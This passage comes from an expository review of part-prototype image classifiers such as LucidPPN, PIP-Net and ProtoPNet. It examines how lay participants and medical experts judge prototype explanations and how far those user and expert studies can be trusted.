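*LucidPPN* (2024) describes a network with one branch for shape and texture, which receives a grayscale copy of the photograph, and another for color. For each prototype and location, the model multiplies the values from the two branches. It keeps the largest product for each prototype and averages these to get the class score.

LucidPPN lets the user see the two values separately. Two matches could both have a product of 0.18, one from 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.2 for color, the other from 0.3 and 0.6. ProtoPNet would give only the combined score, whereas LucidPPN shows that color fits poorly in the first match and fairly well in the second. This separation is built into the model, because the shape and texture branch receives a gray image and has no access to hue. It still receives brightness, which often varies with color, so a yellow patch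 and a dark blue one also differ in the gray image.

For the webbed red feet, this display could have shown that the color matched and the other features did not. If the gray branch had produced the match, the user would still have to guess whether the shape of the feet or the texture of the skin was responsible. LucidPPN also depends on another model, PDiscoNet, for the part outlines it uses during training to place its prototypes on recognizable parts of the object. *OPAL* (2026) lists this dependence among LucidPPN's drawbacks. If PDiscoNet outlines a part badly, LucidPPN may learn the mistake.

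### Teaching the network what to ignore

PIP-Net approaches the problem through training. Before it learns any classes, it sees two altered copies of each photograph, for example with different colors or brightness, and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. PIP-Net applies softmax at each location, so the prototypes' shares add up to 1 and a patch that belongs strongly to one prototype can't belong strongly to another. *Birds look like cars* (2025) gives the loss that aligns the two copies as

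$$\mathcal{L}_A=-\sum_i\log(\mathbf z'_i\cdot\mathbf z''_i),$$

where $\mathbf z'_i$ and $\mathbf z''_i$ are the lists of shares at location $i$ in the two copies. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With three prototypes, shares of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a product of 0.73 and a loss of about 0.3. If the second copy had (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, the product would be about 0.14 and the loss 2.0.

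The network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch to a single prototype. Another loss term prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training images. The network learns the classes only after training on these terms, and it then uses all the loss terms together.

The choice of alterations partly defines similarity. If the copies differ in brightness, the network learns to ignore brightness when matching, much as Bien and Tibshirani chose a distance for handwritten digits that ignores their thickness. This improves on ProtoPNet, where nobody specifies what the distance should ignore. But users who know which properties are ignored still can't tell which of the others produced a match, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net users often find prototypes without a clear concept.

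Schlinge and colleagues tested how well the training works. They slightly changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, all at once, and added a little noise, blur and JPEG compression. PIP-Net's matches moved less than those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and its scores changed less. ProtoPNet was more sensitive when recognizing ten kinds of animal than on the harder bird and car tasks. Schlinge and colleagues think it relies on simpler visual features when a task is easy.

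A steady match can still be hard to interpret. In the same evaluation, all three models had low consistency on birds, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. The researchers' version of the consistency score averages over the marked parts instead of looking for a dominant one, so a prototype that always landed on the beak alone could also score low. But in their examples too, a prototype often seems to show one clear thing in a single photograph and several different things across the whole test set. For a task that included recognizing stripes on zebras, the researchers could hardly guess what the prototypes stood for.

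Newer models have reduced this problem but not solved it. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently each prototype covers the same part across photographs of many kinds of object. Its model scored 16.3%, while PIP-Net scored 10.2% before learning the classes and 6.4% after. On birds, however, learning the classes raised the share of PIP-Net's patches that showed the same part from 37.3% to 47.0%, compared with 54.5% for DisParQ's model. It is hard to tell from these results whether class labels make prototypes clearer or vaguer.

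DisParQ assigns each location in a photograph to one prototype and adds a code for how the part looks in that photograph, such as the type of wheel. Removing these codes lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points in one test. A list of the parts the model found therefore omits much of the information it uses, and the appearance codes have no names.

### Putting prototypes into words

Captions from a vision-language model could supply the names that prototypes lack. They are far easier to read than a row of pictures, but a caption is a second explanation and may not name the feature the classifier used. For the prototype of webbed red feet, the caption "webbed feet" would describe the picture correctly but name the wrong feature.

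Some models link words and features more closely. CFM, which Pardyl and colleagues used for comparison, builds on a network trained to relate images to language, and it names its concepts from a list of words. The names therefore come from the same features as the concepts, without an outside captioner. However, each name must be a word on the list, and the concept it labels may not be uniform. In the test of consistency across many kinds of object, CFM scored 12.4%, higher than PIP-Net but lower than DisParQ, whose concepts have no names.

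A developer can test a label the same way as a picture, by changing the property it names and measuring the score again. If the label "webbed feet" is right, warping the feet should lower the score much more than changing their color. An untested label may do more harm than an unlabeled patch, because users who see only the patch know they are guessing.

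## What lay participants can infer from prototypes

Researchers can measure how well people guess what a prototype stands for. They usually recruit paid online workers, who know what a bird looks like but can't tell 200 species apart. This lack of expertise is useful in one respect, because the participants have to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

### Predicting what the model will do

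Many of these experiments test simulatability, which here means whether a person can predict a model's output from its explanation, by any method. Lipton used the word more strictly, to mean that a person can work through the model's whole calculation.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) contrast an easier and a harder version of the test. In the easier version, a person sees the explanations for several classes and picks the class that the model predicted, so they may simply read the answer off the display. In the harder version, the person first studies some predictions with their explanations, then predicts the model's output for a new image without an explanation. Someone who succeeds at this has learned something about the model that applies to other cases.

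Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't measure whether they can predict the model's behavior. A row of matching bird heads may satisfy someone who can't predict how the model would classify a bird seen from behind. Predicting the model's answer is also different from judging whether that answer is right. Someone could correctly predict that a model will call a bird a chipping sparrow without noticing that the bird is a field sparrow.

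### Typical cases and exceptions

An early study of the Bayesian case model favored prototypes. But unlike ProtoPNet, that model lists the important features beside each typical case, so the result may not apply to ProtoPNet's patches.

Typical cases can also mislead people about how much a class varies. Suppose a woodpecker species has 90 training photographs of red-crowned males and 10 of brown-crowned females, and every prototype shows a male. A person who has seen only the prototypes would probably overgeneralize from them and expect the model to reject a female, although it may recognize females well.

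One remedy is to add criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent poorly. MMD-critic selects both prototypes and criticisms. In the woodpecker example, a brown-crowned female would be a good criticism because it would show that the species doesn't always have a red crown. But criticisms describe the data, so people who want to predict the model's classifications also need to see how the model classifies the criticisms.

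ProtoPNet displays only matches, so users never see the exceptions. Yan and colleagues' ultrasound system even excludes borderline lesions from its prototypes. Adding criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly, would show users these cases.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two kinds of heat map, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM produces heat maps for ordinary networks, while BagNet is a network designed to add up evidence from small regions of an image. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results are several years old and concern some of the earliest part-prototype models.

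In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Five of the ten predictions were wrong. The researchers hid the class names so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

The table shows the percentage of bird predictions that participants believed. Two rows come from a variant, described in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, in which participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted class.

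| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| GradCAM with example photographs | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| BagNet with example photographs | 83.6 | 55.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. The figure is lowest for ProtoPNet, but some of its apparent advantage over heat maps may come from the photographs in its display rather than from the matched parts. These are the photographs that the prototypes came from, and they let users see whole birds of the predicted species. When BagNet's users were also given example photographs, they distinguished correct from wrong predictions better than ProtoPNet's users did, with a gap between the two columns of 28 points compared with about 20 for ProtoPNet.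 This comparison is rough, since each method explained a different model with its own mistakes.

Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They had no comparison group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge, so the experiment can't show that prototypes made people more trusting. Participants may have assumed from the start that the model was usually right. That would have been reasonable, since ProtoPNet classified 79.9% of the test photographs correctly, but it would have misled them in this task, where half the predictions were wrong.

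In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% for GradCAM and 45.6% for BagNet. When the model was wrong, participants' accuracy with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, about as good as guessing.

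In this task, Kim and colleagues tested the prototype models only on correct predictions, because ProtoPNet's explanations already took participants so long to read. We don't know whether prototypes help people find the right species when the model is wrong, which is when they would need the help most. When the prediction is correct, the right species is also the model's output, so the task effectively tests whether participants can predict that output (simulatability).

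The researchers had to simplify ProtoTree a great deal because the full tree has 511 branching points and a decision can take up to ten steps. Participants saw the path the model took and made only the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Their low score doesn't seem to come from confusion about decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly. They could follow the procedure but often disagreed with the network about whether a part was present.

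### Two ideas of similarity

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched, on a scale from 1 to 4. Kim and colleagues removed the scores, weights and heat maps from ProtoPNet's display and shuffled the prototypes so participants couldn't copy the network's judgment.

For ProtoTree, people's ratings and the model's scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. The evidence about ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither statistically significant, and conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently. However, a negative correlation apparently indicates agreement between people and the model, because the strongest match has rank 1. The reported p-values also fit a calculation with only ten data points, probably one for each rank,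 which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

Participants applied their own ratings consistently. With ProtoPNet, they gave an average of 2.9 to the prototypes of species they judged correct and 2.0 or 2.1 to those of species they rejected. They evidently understood that the model chooses the class whose prototypes look most similar, and they followed the same rule by eye. We would expect this from the argument from opaque similarity, according to which people can understand the sum without knowing what the network counts as similar.

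Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. ProtoTree's users rated their understanding between "fair" and "good" after the distinction task, although they had answered correctly only about a third of the time. Across the studies, ratings tended to fall once participants learned their scores. One participant wrote, "I thought I had a good idea of the model", and added that this was apparently wrong.

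Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they needed a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### When participants can see the scores

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raised several objections to *HIVE*. It covered only two prototype models and one data set. It asked participants to rate similarity on a scale, and people may disagree about what "somewhat similar" means. It marked regions with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include areas that barely contributed to the match. It also hid the scores and separated the prototypes by class, so participants didn't see the information in the form the model uses.

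The last objection is fair if we want to know whether people can follow the model's decision, but weaker if we want to know whether they see the similarities the model detects, because visible scores would reveal the answer.

Davoodi and colleagues trained six part-prototype models on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They marked the strongest part of each heat map with an outline instead of a rectangle. They admitted only workers who had passed a qualifying test. Participants took three tests.

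- **Clear prototype.** Participants compared two prototypes from different models and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype marked an identifying part of the animal or car and nothing else.
- **Similar match.** Participants saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it had matched in a new photograph. They chose the pair with the more similar regions, both or neither.
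- **Predicted output.** Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the model had chosen.

The table gives the percentages of prototypes and matches that participants chose, and the percentage of outputs they predicted correctly. Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes are made of pieces that can shift position, and SPARROW trains its prototypes to differ from one another.

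| Model | Clear prototype | Similar match | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |

The first two columns differ most for TesNet and ProtoTree. Participants nearly always found these models' prototypes clear, but usually didn't see the same thing in the region the prototype had matched. A paper that showed only TesNet's prototypes would give a much better impression of the model than one that also showed the matches.

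In an extreme case, Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal groups with only one prototype per group, although the prototypes hardly resembled the regions they matched. A classifier can be right without a close match because the correct class only has to score higher than the others. If a photograph of a fox scores 0.3 for the fox prototype and 0.1 for every other, the model classifies it correctly, even though a person may see no resemblance between the photograph and the prototype.

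ProtoPNet has a strikingly good result in the last column, but participants could have done well without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence score, given as a percentage of the strongest match. The instructions explained that the AI chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, including the strongest ones, class 12 is the obvious answer. The test therefore shows that people can follow the final sum when they see the numbers, but not that they understand the matches.

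Davoodi and colleagues also left out the hardest cases, keeping only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool on birds, ten prototypes reproduced 12% of decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced 39%. Its score of 48.8% therefore comes from the minority of cases in which ten prototypes reproduce the decision. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, so participants saw three class numbers beside each one, which made the guess harder.

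### A driving agent on unfamiliar roads

More recent research also uses prototypes for tasks other than classifying photographs. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) uses them to explain an agent whose neural network had already learned to drive a car in a simple racing game. The prototype model stores one scene for each type of action, such as accelerating or turning left. It then compares the network's features for the current scene with those of each stored scene, using the same kind of similarity score as ProtoPNet.

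Two groups of 25 people saw 20 driving scenes and rated how likely the car was to drive safely in each. One group also saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten that contained new types of road and red obstacles.

The groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. On the unfamiliar ones, the group with prototypes gave ratings closer to the truth, while the other group overestimated the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. They show the differences in ratings in a graph but report no averages or significance test, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the effect was.

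The design also does not establish what the participants learned. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one was a failure, so a person who distrusted anything that looked unlike the prototypes would have been right each time. That habit is useful, but participants might have learned it just as well from a few ordinary screenshots of the training track. To test whether they understood the agent better than that, researchers would need to include unfamiliar scenes that it handles safely and familiar ones in which it crashes.

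Even so, this study comes closer than the others to the harder version of the simulatability test. The prototypes were the same for every scene, so participants couldn't infer the answer from a display made for that particular scene.

Participants also rated how well the prototypes represented each action. They rated automatically selected and hand-picked prototypes about equally for accelerating and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. These ratings don't show which set would have helped participants predict more failures.

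### Finding the part in a new photograph

Pardyl and colleagues tested whether 120 participants could predict where prototypes from DisParQ's model, PIP-Net and CFM would match a new image. For each prototype, participants saw several patches that matched it strongly. They then picked which of four marked regions in the new image the prototype corresponded to, or answered that none did. The correct answer was the region that the model had matched. In separate questions, participants rated how consistently a prototype's patches showed the same feature.

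The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give at most 25%.

| Model | All images | Birds | Cars | Many kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

People can evidently learn something about a prototype from a few patches, even with PIP-Net, a 2023 model. But with the best model, they still chose wrongly in almost a third of cases. They could also choose correctly without knowing which property the model had matched. If the four regions are a head, a wing, a tail and a foot, someone only has to recognize the head, whether the model matched its color or its shape. The questions also didn't cover DisParQ's appearance codes, which carry much of the information it uses to classify.

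The consistency ratings didn't always agree with participants' choices, and researchers relying on ratings alone would have misjudged two comparisons. On images of many kinds of objects, participants gave all three models similarly low ratings but chose the right region far more often with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. On birds, they rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but were no better at locating them than PIP-Net's.

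Automatic measures aren't a reliable substitute either. CFM scored higher than PIP-Net in the automatic test of consistency across many kinds of object, but people located PIP-Net's prototypes slightly more often than CFM's on the same kind of image.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what participants had to work out for themselves.

| Task | What participants saw | What they had to work out | Correct answers |
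|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among four species (Kim and colleagues, ProtoPNet) | Matched regions without scores | Which matches are closest | 54.5% |
| Guess the model's output (Davoodi and colleagues, ProtoPNet) | Matched regions, class numbers and relative scores | Which class has the most evidence | 96.0% |
| Locate a prototype (Pardyl and colleagues, DisParQ) | Several patches and four marked regions | Which part the patches share | 69.1% |
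| Predict safe driving (Vamshi and Yang) | One typical scene per action | Whether the agent can handle a new scene | Not reported |

In the first two rows, participants had essentially the same task, which was to work out what ProtoPNet predicted. The studies used different images and different versions of the model, so the 41-point difference doesn't precisely measure the effect of any one factor. But it is most likely because only one display included the scores. People have much more trouble judging similarities themselves than adding up ones the network has already calculated.

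The displays also differ in the number of examples per prototype. ProtoPNet shows one patch, while Pardyl and colleagues showed several, which lets people rule out some possible meanings of a prototype. Newer models may also have clearer prototypes, but none of these studies separates the effect of a better model from that of a better display.

None of the tasks has participants predict what would happen if one visual property changed. For the prototype of webbed red feet, researchers could show people one bird with red feet that aren't webbed and another with webbed gray feet, and ask which one matches better. The model's scores would give the correct answer. This comparison would directly test whether people know which property a prototype matches, whereas the existing tasks mostly test whether they can follow the sum or recognize a part.

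### What lay participants can't tell us about experts

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is far from real use and suggest, for example, studying bird experts who use a bird-recognition model. They deliberately removed the influence of prior knowledge, but experts rely on that knowledge when making decisions. A radiologist can form a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, and may reject a wrong prediction without help from the prototypes. So a high score from experts would not show that the prototypes helped unless a comparison group judged the same cases without prototypes.

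Expertise might also make prototypes more misleading. A lay participant who sees two matching patches of a breast lesion has no particular theory about why they match, but a radiologist is likely to notice the ragged margins and may conclude that the model used them to make the match. But a radiologist can also see differences between lesions that look identical to most people, and so may notice a bad match that lay participants would miss. We can't tell from the lay studies which effect is stronger.

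Lay participants in *HIVE* spent about 14 minutes on ProtoPNet's explanations, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Clinicians work under time pressure and are responsible for the result, so only studies of clinicians can show how often they accept wrong advice.

Some of the difficulties probably apply to experts too, because they don't depend on what a person knows. For example, when a network responds to traces of image compression, a radiologist can't see those traces either.

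## What experts find when they examine the prototypes

Developers sometimes ask specialists such as radiologists or teachers to review a model's prototypes before anyone relies on its advice. These experts are assessing the model or the data behind it, not diagnosing a patient. Lay participants can say whether two image patches look alike, but a radiologist can also say whether a patch shows a recognized sign of cancer.

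A radiologist who recognizes a clinical sign in a prototype is making a judgment about the image. Radiology training doesn't equip them to tell whether the model responded to that sign, because that depends on the model's calculations. Published ratings mostly concern what experts see in the images, although people easily take them as evidence of what the model responded to.

### Teachers who regrouped student programs

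In one early system, the interactive Bayesian case model (iBCM), experts could change the prototypes as well as look at them. It extends the Bayesian case model, which gives each cluster a prototype and a list of important features. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (*iBCM*, 2015) wanted people with no knowledge of machine learning to be able to improve the clusters. They point out that a data set can often be grouped in several ways that are equally good by the model's measure but not equally useful. For example, a retailer could group customers by what they buy or by where they live, and grouping by location may suit a company whose sales teams already work by region.

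Users of iBCM can suggest a different case as a cluster's prototype or change which of its features count as important, and they indicate how sure they are. If they are "very confident" about a feature, the model makes the change outright. If they are only "somewhat confident" that it matters, the model raises the feature's prior weight from 0.8 towards a maximum of 1, and the result still depends partly on the data. The model then sorts the cases again, starting from a grouping that already reflects the feedback, because a search that started elsewhere might settle on a grouping that doesn't reflect it. If the feedback conflicts with the patterns in the data, the user gets an explanation.

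Teachers of a programming class used iBCM to group their students' assignments for grading. If the model grouped the programs by length, a teacher could mark recursion (a function calling itself) as important and pick a neat recursive program as the prototype. The new clusters might then separate recursive solutions from those that use loops, so the teacher could write one comment for each approach.

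Kim, Glassman and colleagues report that users obtained more satisfactory clusters with iBCM than without interaction. Satisfaction is a sensible measure here, because the right grouping depends on what the user wants it for. But it doesn't measure whether the teachers graded better, and people may prefer a result they helped to produce.

The prototypes in iBCM summarize a data set. A teacher can use them to see what kinds of solution the students wrote and how those solutions differ, and can check this by reading the programs. But studying a case alone is not enough to check why a model gave it a particular label, because that depends on the model's similarity measure and weights.

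### One radiologist and a mammography model

*Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes a ProtoPNet that classifies breast masses on mammograms as benign or malignant. It labeled 68.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 65.4% for an ordinary network of the same type. Training began with 20 prototypes per class, and automatic pruning then removed nine benign and two malignant ones.

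A radiologist with 16 years of experience rated how specific the prototypes remaining after pruning were to their class, on a scale of 1 to 5. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones, so pruning had apparently left many generic prototypes.

She then looked at 30 randomly chosen test images, 15 benign and 15 malignant, each with its best-matching prototype. In 20 of the 30, she thought the matched regions contained similar clinical information. Finally, she rated complete explanations, which showed the model's classification and the two strongest prototypes. She found 89% of them satisfying when the model had predicted a malignant mass and 50% when it had predicted a benign one.

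About a third of the model's malignant predictions on the full test set were wrong, so a radiologist who approves 89% of their explanations is probably approving some that support a wrong answer. The percentages for the 30 images fit 16 satisfying explanations out of 18 malignant predictions and six out of 12 benign ones. If those were the counts, at least three of the 18 masses were benign, since the sample contained only 15 malignant ones. The radiologist would have rejected only two of the 18 explanations, so she would have found the explanation convincing for at least one wrong prediction.

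This may not be a mistake on her part. Carloni asked for low scores when an explanation highlighted irrelevant regions or missed regions she would have focused on. The ratings therefore measure how well the display matches where a radiologist would look, and an explanation could earn a high score by pointing to the right part of the breast even if the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The average ratings also need careful reading because Carloni weights each rating by its own value. Ratings of 1 and 5, for example, average about 4.3 instead of the ordinary 3. This weighting never lowers the average and usually raises it. The matches received 3.2, described in the thesis as slightly positive, but their ordinary average may well have been below the middle of the scale.

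### Two radiologists and a tomosynthesis model

Digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-ray images taken from several angles into a stack of slices. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds lesions in the slices and then classifies them with a ProtoPNet. The data came from only 101 patients, 39 of whom had cancer. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on benign and malignant lesions, was 70%, compared with 64% for an ordinary network.

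Two radiologists rated five prototypes from each class, 22 randomly selected matches, and 22 explanations that each showed the five strongest prototypes. For the explanations, they rated how much they trusted the classification. The table gives the number of ratings of 3 or higher on a 1-to-5 scale, and the average across both radiologists.

| What they rated | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Average rating |
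|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity of matches | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

The malignant prototypes were good in the mammography study but bad in this one, so the two studies don't show that ProtoPNet is generally better at learning signs of either cancer or benign lesions. Berti and colleagues blame their small data set, which also forced them to combine two kinds of abnormality, masses and distortions of the breast tissue. They expect more data to help, but this hasn't been tested yet.

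Both radiologists saw the same model, but one gave an acceptable trust rating to almost twice as many explanations as the other. The mammography study had only one rater, so there is no way to tell how much of its result comes from that person's standards.

Low trust isn't necessarily a bad result, because this model made many mistakes and a radiologist should have distrusted some of its classifications. To tell whether the explanations helped, we would need to know whether the low ratings went to the wrong predictions. The published averages don't separate ratings of wrong predictions from ratings of correct ones.

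One of the radiologists said that parts of the explanations were inconsistent with the signs radiologists learn to read, but added that "the computer probably reads in a different grayscale". But the mismatch could also arise if the model relied on image noise or a quirk of the data set. An expert who assumes that the computer detects more than she can may excuse matches that should worry the developers.

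### The same radiologists as reviewers of the data

The two radiologists reached much more definite conclusions when they reviewed the first stage of the system, which draws boxes around possible lesions. They compared its boxes with the official annotations and found that some annotations were wrong. The data set's guidelines assume that a lesion extends through a quarter of the slices on either side of the marked slice. In scans with several lesions, this rule left some visible lesions without a box, and the system's correct detections of them counted as false alarms.

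Many other false alarms turned out to be real structures such as cysts and lymph nodes. When Berti and colleagues counted all of these findings as correct, the share of correct boxes from the two combined detection networks rose from 31% to 58%, and the share of lesions found rose from 76% to 80%. This scoring is lenient, because a lymph node is not a lesion the system was supposed to find. The missing annotations were errors, however, and another radiologist could confirm them by looking at the same slice.

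This review didn't involve prototypes. It worked well because the radiologists had to decide what an image contained, which they are trained to do, rather than why a model had matched it.

### Medical students compare two ECG models

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to test whether prototypes look better when a model learns them without diagnoses. Their method first learns 1,000 recurring patterns from unlabeled recordings. It then scores how strongly each pattern is associated with each diagnosis by subtracting the pattern's average similarity to recordings without the diagnosis from its average similarity to recordings with it, and dividing by the typical spread of those similarities. The method assigns patterns to diagnoses so that the total score is as high as possible, then projects each assigned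 pattern onto a segment of a real ECG with that diagnosis.

Seven final-year medical students compared these prototypes with those of a model trained on labeled ECGs in the usual way. The students had training in ECG interpretation but were not cardiologists. They judged 20 cases without knowing which model each prototype came from. For each case and model, they said whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the new ECG.

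The students accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes and 66.4% of the other model's. They also accepted 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches and 67.9% of the other model's. The p-value was 0.0156 for both comparisons, the smallest the test can give with seven people, which means every student accepted more of ProtoSSL's prototypes and more of its matches. The students agreed much less about individual cases, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

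This is a better comparison than the radiologists' ratings allow, because strict and lenient students judged both models. The model with the less popular prototypes was more accurate. On a measure of how well a model ranks recordings with a diagnosis above those without it, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.900 and ProtoSSL scored 0.881. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favors patterns that help separate the diagnoses, even if those patterns are not especially typical of any diagnosis. If so, a developer who picks the model with the more convincing prototypes may get the less accurate one.

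The high acceptance rates apply to easy conditions. Song and colleagues included only cases that both models had classified correctly, from four diagnoses, and excluded recordings in which other abnormalities might obscure the main pattern. They acknowledge that acceptance could be lower in practice. They used only correctly classified cases so that students wouldn't mark down an explanation just because the diagnosis was wrong. That is reasonable for comparing prototypes, but it means the study didn't test whether students would recognize a misleading match when the diagnosis was wrong.

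The students also saw only one prototype from each model per case. ProtoSSL used 14 prototypes for each of 71 labels, and its classifier could use all 994 for any diagnosis, so a student who accepted the displayed match had accepted only one piece of the evidence.

### Removing the colored patches

Expert review is most useful when it exposes a fault that does not show up in accuracy figures. Elhadri and colleagues discuss a PIP-Net skin-lesion classifier that had learned prototypes for the colored patches found only beside benign lesions. The classifier used these patches as evidence that a lesion was benign.

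PIP-Net's developers removed the fault by setting the weights of these patch prototypes to zero. Suppose a patch beside a malignant lesion adds 3 points to the benign total, and the lesion itself adds 1 point to the benign total and 2.5 to the malignant one. The model would predict "benign" by 4 points to 2.5. With the patch prototypes switched off, it would predict "malignant" by 2.5 to 1.

The correction may well lower accuracy on test images from the same collection, because in those images a patch does indicate a benign lesion. Developers who looked only at accuracy might therefore put the prototypes back. A fairer test is to add patches to photographs of malignant lesions and check, both before and after the correction, whether the patches change the malignant score.

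That test is also needed because the remaining prototypes may respond partly to the patches, as most of the horse prototypes did to the watermark.

### Faults that ratings of single prototypes miss

Pathak and colleagues examined breast-cancer models more systematically in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*. They tested ProtoPNet, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net on three public mammogram datasets and compared the prototypes with radiologists' annotations. They used this comparison to measure whether a prototype corresponds to an abnormality, whether it consistently represents one kind of abnormality, and whether the prototypes together cover the different kinds.

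The models were about as accurate as black-box models, but their prototypes were not good enough. Some were unrelated to any abnormality, some duplicated others, and some matches were in the wrong place. A model can evidently classify mammograms fairly well with many prototypes that a radiologist would consider useless.

Experts who rate prototypes one at a time can easily miss duplication. If all ten of a model's prototypes show the same kind of ragged margin, a radiologist may rightly give each one the top score. The average would be perfect, even though the model has no prototype for calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer). To find such gaps, reviewers would have to see the whole set and ask what is missing.

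Comparison with annotations is also unaffected by a rater's mood or generosity, and researchers can apply it to thousands of images. But it still depends on the quality of the annotations, which the tomosynthesis study gives some reason to doubt. Like ratings, it can't show which property of an annotated mass the network matched.

### What an expert's approval measures

A high approval rate can mean little, as a dental study illustrates. *CaliDent-Net* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sorts dental X-rays into cavities, fillings, implants and impacted teeth, and displays similar X-rays from the training set with each prediction. A clinician judged 40 randomly chosen retrievals and found 38 consistent with the predicted category.

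The clinician co-wrote the paper and knew what the system was supposed to do. Even without bias, 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 99%. Miao and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and call for independent dentists who don't know the study's purpose, scoring rules fixed in advance, a measure of agreement between raters, and annotations of the lesions themselves.

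Those improvements would help, but the question was also too easy. The model classified 96.4% of the test images correctly, so images with the same label must lie close together in its latent space. If it predicts "implant" and retrieves X-rays near its prototype for implants, nearly all of them will show implants. We would expect a retrieval rate of roughly 95% from the accuracy alone, and that rate does little to explain why a particular X-ray received its label.

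The retrieved X-rays also play no part in the prediction. The model calculates its scores from one learned vector per class and looks up similar training images only for display. Unlike ProtoPNet, it has no projection step that replaces the learned vectors with features of real images. Its display is close to what Lipton classed as post hoc explanation by example. A dentist could approve every image shown without reviewing anything the model used to make its prediction.

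Authors may have rated patches in the tomosynthesis study too. The paper doesn't name the raters, but it credits two authors who work in radiology departments with "validation". Someone who has worked on a system for months will have learned how to read its displays and may also want it to succeed. Using co-authors is practical, though, because radiologists' time is expensive and a co-author is the most likely to agree to do the rating.

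Summaries of such small studies can become more favorable when others repeat them. Carloni lists as a key finding that the explanations "are aligned with a radiologist's viewpoint", although the radiologist was dissatisfied with half of the explanations for benign predictions. Berti and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the mammography model, later wrote that "radiologists" had found its explanations intuitive, but the thesis describes feedback from only one radiologist.

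A more basic problem is that experts may approve a prototype because it looks familiar. ProtoPNet takes every malignant prototype from an image of a real malignant lesion, so many of them will show a recognizable sign of cancer regardless of what the network responds to. In the tomosynthesis study, the researchers cropped the images to the lesion before training, so even a patch chosen at random might get a fairly good rating.

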